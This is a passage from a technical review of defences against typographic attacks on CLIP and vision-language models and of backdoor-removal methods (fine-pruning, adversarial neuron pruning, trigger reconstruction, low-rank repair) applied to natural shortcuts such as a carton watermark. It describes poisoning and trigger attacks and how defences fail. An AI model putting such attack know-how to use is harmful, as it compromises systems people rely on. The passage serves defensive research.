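where $o$ is the head's output. This is the attention a patch receives multiplied by how much its contribution differs from the head's overall output. The published score takes the ratio before averaging, so the match is only approximate, but it suggests that no random direction needs to represent text.

The scoring uses 1,280 unlabelled pictures with text added at the edge. It took 7.5 seconds for ViT-B/16 and 45.7 seconds for ViT-bigG on one A100 graphics processor. Across five models, accuracy on RTA-100 rose by 12.4 to 22.8 points, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by an average of half a point.

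The exact cut-off matters little near the default, but a much higher one selects too few heads. With ViT-H, cut-offs of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations selected 24, 15 and 4 heads, and gave 75.9%, 76.3% and 66.5% on RTA-100.

### A sparse dictionary for each head

In November 2026 the same group described a way to find the heads without adding text to any picture. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, they train a sparse dictionary for each head on ImageNet pictures without their labels. The dictionary breaks the head's output down into a few entries, much as a sparse autoencoder breaks down an image vector.

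The researchers give each dictionary entry a *clarity score*, which is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the pictures that activate it most. An entry for Siamese cats has a high score because its pictures look alike. An entry for lettering may respond to product labels, engraved plaques and watermarks, which have little else in common, so its score is low. In ViT-B/16, two of the text entries scored 0.23 and 0.27, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 for two object entries.

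A head's score is the average over its entries, and the method selects heads whose scores are more than one standard deviation below their layer's average. Someone could use this method without knowing that text is the problem, but only because text happens to produce scattered sets of pictures. Other features that produce scattered sets would also give low scores, and suppressing those heads could do harm.

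The researchers compared the selected heads with random ones, a check missing from many of the earlier pruning studies. In each of five models, they switched off 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the selected set. The average change in accuracy on images with added text ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and average clean accuracy fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. The selected heads beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG.

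The clarity score can fail when the pictures used for scoring contain the same few words. CLIP gives similar vectors to pictures that contain the same word, so a text entry can look like an object entry. With five words repeated across the pictures, the rank correlation between the score and the measured effect of suppressing each head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, avoided the problem.

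The researchers also tried a text score like the one from July, but it used dictionary entries instead of random directions. A simpler version with no dictionary ranked the heads slightly better (its correlation with the measured effects in ViT-B/16 was 0.65, compared with 0.57). The dictionary is therefore most useful for the clarity score, which reached 0.71 and needs no added text.

### Suppressing a head only when it is unusually active

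Switching off a head on every picture also removes whatever it contributes when there is no text. The November method includes a version that decides separately for each picture. It measures the length $\varphi$ of the vector that a head adds to the class token, and suppresses the head only if

$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\varphi$ on text-free pictures. If $\mu=2$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\theta=1$, the head stays on until $\varphi$ exceeds 2.5.

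The next table gives averages over five models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG. The last column uses 5,000 ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image editor added wrong class names as neon signs, street signs, engraved plates, watermarks and other kinds of text.

| | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Varied added text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
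| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Random directions (July) | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Clarity score, always suppressed | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity score, suppressed when active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |
| Text score, always suppressed | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Text score, suppressed when active | 81.2% | 69.4% | 76.2% |

All the 2026 versions beat the two older methods on both kinds of attack. The July method does best on both, so training dictionaries did not improve the defence itself. The Dyslexify row comes from the November group's rerun. Dyslexify's originally published figures average 68.5% on RTA-100, which narrows the difference.

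On Disentangling, the new method's clarity score was 82.4%, compared with 67.8% for Defense-Prefix and 63.7% for Dyslexify. The comparison is not exact, because the published percentages are consistent with a test set of 160 photographs for the new method and 180 for the other two. The difference in test sets probably doesn't favor the new method, since the unmodified models did worse on its set than on the 180 photographs used in July.

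Suppressing heads only when they are active helps most where constant suppression reduces clean accuracy. With the clarity score, ViT-bigG lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy under constant suppression and 0.4 under the conditional version. However, switching from constant to conditional suppression lowered its accuracy on RTA-100 from 74.7% to 70.6%.

Some of the settings count fairly ordinary activity as "unusually active." The researchers chose $\theta$ separately for each model and score, and in four of the ten cases the best value was 0.25. If $\varphi$ follows a bell curve on clean pictures, it exceeds that threshold on 40% of them. In those cases, accuracy on clean pictures must drop so little partly because the heads matter little there, not only because the method leaves them alone. Choosing $\theta$ also requires attacked pictures with class labels, so this version isn't fully label-free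 even when the heads are chosen without labels.

### Suppressing directions inside the encoder

Switching off a whole attention head has the same drawback as hard-pruning a filter, because it removes everything the head carries. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* describes a narrower intervention. The method compares ImageNet-100 pictures with and without pasted words, finds the autoencoder components that respond to the words, and suppresses those components in CLIP's last layer. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100 and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling.

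In the same tests, Defense-Prefix reached 73% on RTA-100 and 83% on Disentangling. Using both methods together gave 88% on Disentangling but still 73% on RTA-100. One method changes the image vector and the other changes the text vectors, so their effects can plausibly add up, though they didn't on RTA-100.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, work with the connections between heads and feedforward layers. They find the connections that carry an attack and estimate, from pairs of pictures, the direction $v$ in which text moves the activations $h$ at each patch. While the model runs, they replace $h$ with

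$$h-\alpha\,\max(c,0)\,v,\qquad c=\frac{h^\top v}{\|v\|^2},$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the intervention. With $\alpha=1$, this is the projection used for artifact directions, except that it leaves the activations alone when they point away from the text direction. Their tests showed that this can defend CLIP against typographic attacks.

### Register neurons

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* uses neurons that are unrelated to text. Vision transformers often produce a few patch tokens with extremely large values, usually in areas with little detail, such as plain backgrounds. These tokens store information about the whole image instead of their own patch. The researchers traced them to a small set of *register neurons* in the feedforward layers. In one CLIP ViT-B/16, fewer than ten neurons in a single layer appeared to cause the large values.

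The researchers can choose which patches lose their content by changing where the register neurons are active. A text detector first finds the largest piece of text. The intervention then copies each register neuron's highest activation to the patches containing that text and sets the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else.

On RTA-100, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 50.5% to 7.5% by changing about 0.02% of the neurons. Painting over the text with its average colour reduced the share to 7.6%. The intervention therefore works about as well as hiding the text, and it relies on the detector to find the text. These figures aren't comparable with the accuracies above because the test gave CLIP only two options, the true class and the written one.

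Register neurons can't simply be pruned. When the researchers set them to zero everywhere, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%.

### Changes to weights and changes at run time

The "iPod" edit changes the model's weights, as do repairs that fine-tune CLIP and then mix the old and new weights, so anyone who copies the edited weights gets the repair. Most methods in this section instead change the calculation each time the model runs.

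Even when the list of suppressed heads is fixed, as in *Dyslexify*, editing the model's weights isn't enough to make the change. The method removes a head's contribution to the class token but keeps its contributions to the patches. The same weights produce both, so setting them to zero would remove both. The software that runs the model must therefore apply this selective removal, or the model will run unrepaired.

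A run-time rule is useful because someone can turn it off, so the same copy of CLIP could ignore writing when it classifies objects and read normally when it sorts scanned documents. Conditional suppression is meant to make this choice automatically, but it depends on how active a head is, not on whether the text is misleading, so a correct label on a package can trigger it as easily as a false one.

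### Text in larger vision-language models

Many larger models use a vision encoder to give a language model information about a picture. They often pass on the patch tokens as well as the class token, or have no class token at all. Information about text in the picture can then reach the language model through the patch tokens even if it is kept out of the class token. *Dyslexify* acknowledges this as a limitation of its method.

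*When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) shows how much the patch tokens matter in a model trained to read "squint text". Replacing the tokens over and around the writing with the average of the picture's other tokens lowered reading accuracy from 90.5% to 71.5%, while replacing the same number of tokens elsewhere left it at 91.0%. The model still read most of the words after losing 38% of its visual tokens, so information about the words had probably spread beyond the patches that contained them.

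To block these routes, the July and November studies set the selected heads' outputs to zero for every token. The gains were small. In the November study, Gemma-3 12B answered 94.6% of questions correctly on clean pictures and 49.9% on the easiest set of attacked pictures. Suppression raised accuracy on the attacked pictures to 52.3%, recovering about a twentieth of the loss. Qwen3-VL models improved by a similar amount, and InternVL3.5 models hardly changed.

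In Gemma, random heads from the same layers worked about as well as the selected heads on the easy and medium questions. The selected heads did better only on the hardest set, by 28 questions out of 3,166. This evidence is much weaker than that for CLIP, where random sets usually did harm.

### Unfamiliar writing and real watermarks

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* lists handwriting, extreme warping and very faint text as possible ways around its defence. Handwriting has been partly tested, because RTA-100 and the sticky-note photographs contain handwritten words. But those words are meant to be legible and sit on flat notes or tags, so they provide little evidence about scrawled, curved or distorted writing.

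None of these methods has been tested against an attacker who knows which heads are switched off. *Dyslexify* argues that such a test isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written text. But an attacker could still search slowly without gradients, by trying many words, fonts and positions and keeping whichever fools the repaired model most often.

The repairs may work on unfamiliar scripts. When the November group replaced real words with scrambled characters, their text score ranked the heads almost exactly as it had with real words in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and similarly in ViT-H (0.79). The heads seem to respond to the shapes of writing, whether or not the words mean anything, so the carton watermark might activate them too.

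Nobody in these studies tested that watermark, and the result is hard to predict. A typographic attack works because the written word matches a class name, while the watermark became associated with cartons through the training pictures. If that association depends on the general look of the characters, it could reach the class token through other heads. One could find out by laying the characters over every ImageNet validation picture, as Li and colleagues did, and comparing the results with the text heads on and off.

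## Backdoor removal applied to natural shortcuts

A planted backdoor outwardly resembles the carton watermark. In both cases, a small pattern unrelated to the object pushes pictures of many different things towards one class. Someone with a watermark problem might therefore hope to borrow the methods security researchers use to remove backdoors.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a review, state the resemblance formally. Let $Z$ be the trigger, with $Z=0$ when there is none, and let $y_t$ be the attacker's class. In the poisoned training data,

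$$P(Y=y_t\mid Z\neq 0)=1,$$

while in ordinary use the trigger has no bearing on the label. An artifact cue fits the same description, except that the probability need not be exactly 1.

The review calls an attack *dirty-label* if the attacker changes the labels of the stamped pictures to $y_t$, and *clean-label* if the attacker stamps only pictures that already belong to $y_t$. The carton watermark is in effect an unintentional clean-label backdoor. Most attacks in the experiments below are dirty-label, which affects how far their results apply to natural shortcuts like the watermark.

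The usual measure of backdoor removal is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered pictures that the network assigns to the attacker's class. A good repair brings this rate close to zero without lowering accuracy on clean pictures.

### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor relies on units that stay inactive on clean pictures. The defender runs clean validation pictures through the network, records each unit's average activation, and removes units, starting with the least active, until accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, kept this drop in accuracy below 2%. The defender then briefly retrains the network on the clean pictures.

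Retraining alone would often fail. The gradient for a weight leaving a unit is the unit's activation multiplied by an error signal. If the unit outputs 0 on every clean picture, the gradient is 0 too, and the weight that passes on the trigger never changes. Pruning deals with such units directly, and retraining then repairs some of the damage. (EGEM also damps units that are silent on clean data, but it scales them down instead of removing them.)

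### Adversarial neuron pruning

Adversarial neuron pruning, or ANP, ignores how active a unit is. It removes units whose slight disturbance makes the network misclassify clean pictures. Each unit $i$ gets a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its incoming weights $w$, and the method chooses the masks by solving

$$\min_{m}\;\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta_i|,|\xi_i|\le\varepsilon}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

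Here $L$ is the error on clean pictures, $b$ is the units' biases, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are disturbances no larger than $\varepsilon$. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second is the error under the worst disturbance allowed. The method prunes units whose masks end up near zero.

In an invented example, this can expose a silent unit. On a clean picture, a watermark unit receives a weighted input of 3 and has a bias of −4, so the sum is −1 and the rectifier outputs 0. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, the worst disturbance raises the input to 4.2 and the bias to −2.4. The sum is now 1.8, so the unit fires and moves the prediction towards "carton". If the mask is 0, the same disturbance gives only $0.4\times3-2.4=-1.2$, and the unit stays silent. Lowering the mask therefore protects clean pictures from this disturbance without reducing accuracy on them.

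### Reconstructing a trigger and unlearning it

The third approach searches for the trigger itself. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, write the search for class $c$ as

$$\min_{m,p}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f(x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m),\,c\big)\Big]+\lambda\|m\|_1,$$

where $p$ is a pattern and $m$ is now a mask over the picture, with values between 0 and 1. The first term rewards patterns that turn clean pictures into class $c$. The second rewards small masks. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method of this type, repeats the search for every class and treats an unusually small mask as a sign of a backdoor.

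To make the network unlearn the pattern, the defender pastes it onto clean pictures, keeps their true labels, and trains the network on both the altered and unaltered pictures. Reconstructing the pattern is useful only when nobody knows what the cue looks like. If the cue is a known watermark, the defender can paste on the watermark itself, as Li and colleagues did when they retrained on altered data.

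### Results on planted backdoors

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples through Unlearning* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) compared six defences against up to twelve attacks, using the default attack settings of BackdoorBench, a common benchmark. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, and each defence received clean pictures equal to 1% of it. The next table covers two attacks on one type of ResNet-18. The patch attack stamps a small pattern on the picture, and the blended attack mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate.

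| | Before repair | Fine-pruning | ANP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 91.3% / 95.0% | 90.5% / 1.1% | 82.9% / 0.0% |
| Patch, GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | 97.6% / 95.5% | 98.4% / 0.0% | 96.4% / 0.0% |
| Patch, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 67.2% / 87.4% | 61.1% / 0.0% | 61.7% / 0.0% |
| Patch, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 55.9% / 100% | 48.4% / 0.3% | 51.2% / 2.4% |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% / 99.9% | 91.7% / 10.0% | 87.0% / 5.3% |
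| Blended, GTSRB | 98.6% / 100% | 97.0% / 89.7% | 92.9% / 5.9% |
| Blended, CIFAR-100 | 69.3% / 96.0% | 55.8% / 40.0% | 64.6% / 83.3% |
| Blended, Tiny-ImageNet | 55.8% / 99.7% | 46.6% / 96.7% | 55.2% / 75.4% |

Both methods remove the patch almost completely. The blended pattern often survives, and on Tiny-ImageNet neither method comes close to removing it. A pattern spread over the whole picture probably activates many units that ordinary pictures also activate, so there are few units to remove that are silent on ordinary pictures. The amount of data may matter too, since 1% of CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet is only five pictures per class. The carton watermark covers a limited strip, like the patch, but it is often half transparent, like the blended pattern, and it resembles other lettering.

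On GTSRB, fine-pruning lowers clean accuracy by an average of 0.4 points across eight of the nine attacks. The average across all nine is a gain of 5.8 points, but that gain comes from the remaining attack, which had already reduced the network's accuracy to 42.6%.

Three of the CIFAR-10 attacks are closer to natural artifacts. Two of them, label-consistent and sinusoidal, are clean-label attacks. Fine-pruning left their success rates at 31.4% and 30.5%, while ANP brought both below 0.1%. But these are extreme cases. Each class is a tenth of CIFAR-10, so poisoning 10% of the data without changing labels means marking every training picture in the target class. Both networks started with a clean accuracy of only about 84.5%, probably because they had seen no unmarked examples of that class. By contrast, more than half of the carton pictures have no watermark.

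The third is a *semantic* backdoor, which needs no added pattern. The attacker labels green cars as frogs, so the trigger is a colour that real cars have. After fine-pruning or ANP, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time. Every success rate published for this attack is a multiple of 20%, so the test may have used as few as five pictures, and differences between methods are weak evidence that one works better than another.

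Min and colleagues' method did best overall. It trains the network to do badly on clean pictures and identifies the classes whose final-layer weights change abnormally. It then restores the network, resets those classes' weights and retrains with a penalty that pushes them away from their old direction. The average attack success rate fell to 1.2% on CIFAR-10, 2.5% on GTSRB and 0% on CIFAR-100. They adjusted their own settings for each dataset, which may have helped.

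### When the validation pictures contain the watermark

Fine-pruning depends on validation images that don't contain the trigger. This is a reasonable assumption for an attacker's pattern, which few ordinary images contain, but new images from the same source will often contain a natural artifact.

Suppose a unit outputs 5 on pictures with the watermark and 0 on all others. If the validation pictures never show the mark, the unit averages 0 and fine-pruning removes it first. Now suppose half the validation pictures are cartons and half are crates, and 44% of the cartons have the mark. The unit's average is

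$$0.5\times0.44\times5=1.1.$$

A useful unit that averages 0.8, perhaps one that responds to cardboard flaps, is now pruned before the artifact unit. The order reverses once more than 16% of the validation pictures have the mark, because the artifact unit's average then exceeds $0.16\times5=0.8$.

The network can then relearn whatever pruning removed during the retraining step, because using the watermark still lowers the training error if the retraining pictures include marked cartons. ANP has a similar weakness, because its first term measures error on the same pictures and so favours keeping any unit that helps classify them.

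On a sample of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the watermark unit's average activation falls to 0.0022, so it would be pruned early. But a legitimate unit that outputs 2 on every picture of a single class and 0 on all others averages 0.002, so it would be pruned even earlier.

ImageNet's validation pictures contain no watermarked cartons, so they meet fine-pruning's condition. But real units are less specific than the one in the example. The VGG16 filter that detects watermarks on whistles and mops also responds to whiskers and spider's webs, so it activates on clean pictures too. An attacker's trigger is more likely to have units that respond only to it, because it can be unlike anything else in the data.

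### Why a natural cue is usually weaker

To fit dirty-label examples, a network has to predict the label tied to the trigger, even though the object in the picture indicates a different one. A natural cue indicates the same label as the object, so training pushes the network less strongly to use it.

Suppose a two-class network already recognises boxes but gives the watermark no weight yet. On a marked carton, the box contributes a score of 3 towards "carton", so the probability of "carton" is 0.95 and the error is 0.05. If an attacker instead marks a crate and labels it "carton", the crate contributes −3, the probability of "carton" is 0.05, and the error is 0.95. The gradient for the watermark's weight is the watermark unit's activation times the error, so it is about 20 times as large in the attacker's case.

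Planted triggers are also far more common in training data than natural shortcuts. The benchmark attacks poisoned 10% of the training pictures. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, so a mark on 43.8% of one class's pictures appears in only about 0.04% of the whole training set.

The watermark studied by Li and colleagues raised the average probability of "carton" by only 7.6 points in ResNet-50, whereas a successful backdoor sends nearly every picture to the attacker's class. Attack success rate is therefore a poor measure for most natural cues. A watermark could move few pictures to "carton" and still cause many errors, so studies would need to report artifact accuracy as well.

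### Backdoor-like patterns in ordinary networks

Some patterns control an ordinary network as strongly as a planted trigger does. Tao and colleagues searched for them in 56 models that other people had trained on unpoisoned data, 40 of them image classifiers. They used the same kind of optimisation as trigger reconstruction and found 315 patterns, which they call *natural backdoors*. In one VGG16, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made the network assign 93.8% of ImageNet's validation pictures to one class. In 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best patch found for each network succeeded 88.3% of the time on average.

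These patterns seem to come largely from the training data, and less from the architecture or training settings. When Tao and colleagues built patterns to work on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others, most succeeded more than 70% of the time.

A natural backdoor differs from an artifact cue because an optimiser generates its pattern, which need not appear in any training picture. Trigger reconstruction therefore may not find an unknown watermark. A search aimed at "carton" would probably find some small pattern that works, but that pattern need not look like the watermark or use the same units, and unlearning it might leave the watermark's effect intact.

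Fine-pruning hardly affected natural backdoors. Patches had the same success rates on pruned CIFAR-10 networks as on the originals, and patterns that change a picture's overall style succeeded only slightly less often. Tao and colleagues report similar results for ANP without giving figures. They argue that these methods fail because they target abnormal behaviour, while natural backdoors exploit features learned from normal data.

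Another possible reason is that they searched for new patterns in the repaired network after pruning, whereas tests of planted backdoors only check whether the original trigger still works. A network could stop responding to one pattern and still be vulnerable to the next one the optimiser finds, so the two kinds of result are not directly comparable. For a watermark, the easier test of the original pattern is the relevant one, because the watermark does not change in response to the repair.

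### What hardening changed

*Hardening* worked better. It repeatedly generates new triggers, pastes them onto training pictures, and retrains the network on those pictures with their true labels. Tao and colleagues hardened one CIFAR-10 network against small patches and, separately, against style changes, then searched for new patterns of several kinds.

| | Before | Hardened against patches | Hardened against style changes |
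| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 93.1% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Success of a fixed patch | 95.0% | 26.9% | 82.1% |
| Success of a patch that varies with the picture | 75.4% | 11.5% | 52.9% |
| Success of replacing half the picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success of a colour filter | 47.6% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Success of a "sunrise" style | 89.9% | 73.3% | 35.8% |

Hardening against fixed patches also protected the network against moving ones, so the protection extends beyond the exact patterns used in training. It protected the network much less against changes of style. The result in the half-picture row is less worrying than it looks, because replacing half a picture with part of an image from another class gives the network real evidence for that class.

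This is some reason to think hardening would reduce sensitivity to an unknown sticker or logo. But the test used only optimiser-generated patterns, and hardening retrains the whole network, so it lacks the narrow targeting that makes direct edits attractive. Hardening also relies on correctly labelled training pictures. If those include watermarked cartons, training still rewards the network for using the watermark.

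### Cues learned from a handful of pictures

An artifact doesn't have to be common for a network to learn it. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a few training pictures of one class, without changing any labels, and trained a network from scratch. They measured its influence by a *spurious score*, the share of test pictures $x$ for which

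$$f_c(x\text{ with the pattern})-f_c(x)>\frac{1}{K},$$

where $f_c$ is the probability given to the marked class and $K$ is the number of classes. With strong random noise over the whole picture, the score rose markedly after only one to three marked pictures, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000.

Small squares were harder to learn than larger patterns, and on CIFAR-10 neither ResNets nor VGG16 learned one from a few examples. Across seven patterns, the average score rose with the size of the pixel change (correlation 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset). A faint watermark on three pictures would therefore probably have little effect.

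Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of these experiments, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy on pictures with the pattern began to fall further once about 10 to 100 training pictures had it.

The effect also occurs with natural backgrounds. Yang and colleagues removed one setting, such as autumn scenery, from a set of photographs and then put back ten pictures of a single class in that setting. In five of nine trials, this significantly changed how often the network assigned other objects in the same setting to that class.

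### Why deleting the marked pictures was not enough

Someone who finds the marked pictures might remove them from the training data and adjust the network as if it had never seen them. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. These methods were developed for deleting people's data on request, not as backdoor defences. The simpler one continues training for 70 epochs on the remaining pictures. The other uses *influence functions*, which estimate the weights that training would have produced without the set $S$ of deleted pictures:

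$$\theta_{-S}\approx\theta+\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the current weights, $n$ is the number of training pictures, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. Neither method worked, as the spurious scores stayed about the same on all three datasets with anywhere from 3 to 100 marked pictures.

The gradients plausibly explain both failures. Continued training uses pictures without the pattern, so weights that respond only to the pattern get no correction. This is exactly true for weights attached to a corner pixel in MNIST, because that pixel is black in every ordinary digit. Influence functions depend on the gradients of the deleted pictures, which are close to zero if the network classifies those pictures almost perfectly. The estimated effect of deleting them may then be almost nothing. The estimate is also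 only first-order and can be far off for a large network.

Prevention worked better. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or noise added to the training pictures reduced the spurious score with little loss of accuracy, but neither eliminated it. For an already trained network, these results favour interventions that act on the response itself, such as pruning or training on correctly labelled pictures that contain the mark.

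### Low-rank repair of backdoors in 2026

The method in *LoRA as Oracle* combines trigger reconstruction with a restricted weight edit. It uses *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves a layer's weights $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to them:

$$W'=W+\tfrac{1}{r}BA.$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, so their product has rank at most $r$. With $r=1$, the product would be a rank-one update like those used for rewriting, but both factors are learned during training, whereas rewriting fixes one direction in advance. Arazzi and Nocera use $r=8$.

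The method first looks for the class the attacker targeted. For each class, it trains an addition $\Delta W$ that moves the network towards that class, then measures the addition's relative size and its alignment with the existing weights. A class that needs only a small, well-aligned change is suspicious, because the network may already contain a shortcut to it. The method then reconstructs a trigger for that class. If the trigger's mask is compact, the method unlearns the trigger by training only $A$ and $B$. If the mask spreads over the whole picture, it fine-tunes the network on clean pictures instead.

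The next table compares repairs on networks where the method had found the right class. The attacks poisoned 20% of the training data, and every repair used clean pictures equal in number to 5% of that data.

| | Clean accuracy | Mean attack success rate | Median attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-rank repair | 78.2% | 19.9% | 9.7% |
| ANP | 76.9% | 32.2% | 9.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 72.6% | 32.6% | 12.8% |
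| Neural attention distillation | 64.5% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

No method is best on both measures. The low-rank repair preserves the most accuracy, but its mean attack success rate of 19.9% is still high. The rate also varies widely, averaging 46.1% for patches on CIFAR-100 and 3.2% for blended patterns on GTSRB. Even planted backdoors, which these methods were designed to remove, don't yet have a dependable repair.

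The clean-label experiment is more relevant to watermarks. Arazzi and Nocera used an attack called Narcissus, which adds a faint, optimised pattern to the whole picture and keeps the correct labels. Both versions of their search missed the attacker's class in three of four CIFAR-10 networks, and the researchers found the same weakness in other detectors. The repair worked when they supplied the class. On three convolutional networks, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to between 0.2% and 8.7%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.9 to 4.9 points. On a vision transformer, the success rate fell to zero, but clean accuracy fell by 14 points.

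The hardest step in this experiment, identifying the affected class, is needed only when looking for unknown artifacts, because anyone who has noticed the carton watermark already knows its class. Detection also becomes less reliable as the trigger becomes rarer. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the method included the right class among its candidates only 42% of the time, and the carton watermark is more than 20 times rarer than that trigger.

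Arazzi and Nocera also ran the whole procedure on 48 networks with no planted backdoor. It raised a false alarm on 12 of them, reconstructed a trigger and unlearned it, which lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2.7 points. Some of those alarms may have been responses to natural shortcuts, but Arazzi and Nocera measured only the lost accuracy, so the results don't show whether any of the 12 networks became less dependent on a misleading cue.

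### How little direct evidence there is

In their review, Liu and colleagues propose using backdoor defences against spurious correlations as a direction for future research. They note that only a few works connect the two fields, and cite three. One argues that the two problems are closely related, and the other two treat a backdoor as a spurious correlation in order to defend against it.

None of the removal results above comes from a network that learned a watermark, a ruler or a written word from an ordinary dataset. Tao and colleagues' patterns came from an optimiser, the benchmark triggers came from simulated attackers, and the experiment with natural backgrounds did not include a repair. The rank-one edits by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues are a partial exception, because the team tried the same method on backdoors and on coloured patches in skin-lesion pictures. But those edits need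 pairs of pictures with and without a known cue, and most backdoor defences are designed to work without such pairs.

One could test this directly by fine-pruning two copies of a carton classifier, one with unmarked validation pictures and the other with a set in which 44% of the cartons have the watermark, and measuring how often each copy mistakes a watermarked crate for a carton. If the dormant-unit example is a fair guide, the first copy should make fewer of these mistakes. If both copies do equally badly, the more likely problem is that the watermark shares its units with ordinary features.

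## Edited models under distribution shift

Researchers tested most of the repairs described so far on pictures much like the ones used to make them. In use, a classifier also receives photographs that are blurred, badly lit or heavily compressed, and sometimes drawings. The edit may have made the network worse at handling such pictures in general, including those without the artifact. Or the network may handle them as well as before, but the repair may stop working, so that a watermark with no influence on the output in a sharp photograph affects it again in a blurred one.

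### Two penalties

Brown and colleagues measured the two problems separately. Let $f$ be the original network and $f'$ the edited one. Let $D_{\text{orig}}$ be the ordinary test pictures and $D_{\text{edit}}$ the pictures the edit was meant to repair, and let a tilde mark a shifted copy of either set, for example a blurred one. The two penalties are

$$P_{\text{orig}}=\mathrm{Acc}(f',\tilde D_{\text{orig}})-\mathrm{Acc}(f,\tilde D_{\text{orig}}),$$

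$$P_{\text{edit}}=\mathrm{Acc}(f',\tilde D_{\text{edit}})-\mathrm{Acc}(f',D_{\text{edit}}).$$

A negative value means a loss of accuracy. Here is an invented example for a watermark repair.

| | Original network | Edited network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean pictures, sharp | 80% | 79% |
| Clean pictures, blurred | 60% | 57% |
| Watermarked pictures, sharp | 60% | 74% |
| Watermarked pictures, blurred | 45% | 51% |

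On the original task, the edited network scored 57 on blurred pictures, three points below the unedited network's 60. It also lost one point on sharp pictures, so only two of the three points reflect greater sensitivity to blur.

The edited-task penalty is 51 − 74 = −23 points. It compares the edited network only with itself, so it includes the difficulty that blur adds for any network. The original network lost 15 points on the same watermarked pictures. The other 8 points are the drop in the edit's benefit, from 14 points to 6. An edit that did nothing would have a penalty of −15 and so appear better than this one, even though this one is more accurate on both sharp and blurred watermarked pictures.

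The edit closes (74 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 70%, of the artifact gap on sharp pictures and (51 − 45)/(60 − 45), or 40%, on blurred ones.

### What Brown and colleagues edited

The study used a VGG16 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and CLIP's ViT-L/14. The edits for the first two networks came from the snow task and the restyling pipeline of Santurkar and colleagues. Combining 17 concepts with eight styles gave 136 sets of restyled pictures.

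Each edit used ten training pictures from every class that had enough, so every class in the test had also appeared in training. This is easier than the 2021 experiments, in which all the exemplars came from a single class. The study therefore does not show whether an edit that carries over to new classes still does so when the pictures are corrupted.

To test distribution shift, Brown and colleagues used three variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains ordinary test pictures corrupted by effects such as blur and simulated weather. ImageNet-R contains paintings and drawings of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a group of ResNet-50 networks misclassified. They also ran the ImageNet-C programs on the restyled pictures, applying 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths each to produce 95 corrupted versions of each test set.

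They compared rewriting with several kinds of fine-tuning. Some versions trained one layer, or every layer up to it, to give the same output for the restyled picture as for the original. Others used class labels and trained either the whole network or every layer from a chosen one onwards. They also tried a rank-limited edit that does not use the matrix $C$ to choose the direction of the change.

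### Nearly every edit cost robustness

Both penalties were negative for nearly every edit, but their size, which the study shows only in graphs, depended on the method and the layer. At all five corruption strengths, a rewritten VGG16 lost less accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures than one with a single fine-tuned layer. Both methods change the same kind of layer towards the same target outputs, so the difference probably comes from how tightly rewriting restricts the change.

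In both VGG16 and the transformer, corrupting the restyled pictures lowered accuracy on them after rewriting, but by less than after fine-tuning several layers, with or without labels. The edit that only limited the rank did poorly on this measure in both networks, although it had done well enough on uncorrupted pictures for Brown and colleagues to credit the rank limit with much of rewriting's benefit. The choice of direction may therefore matter more for whether a repair holds up under corruption than for whether it works in the first place, but the fall in accuracy also depends on how much an edit achieved to begin with.

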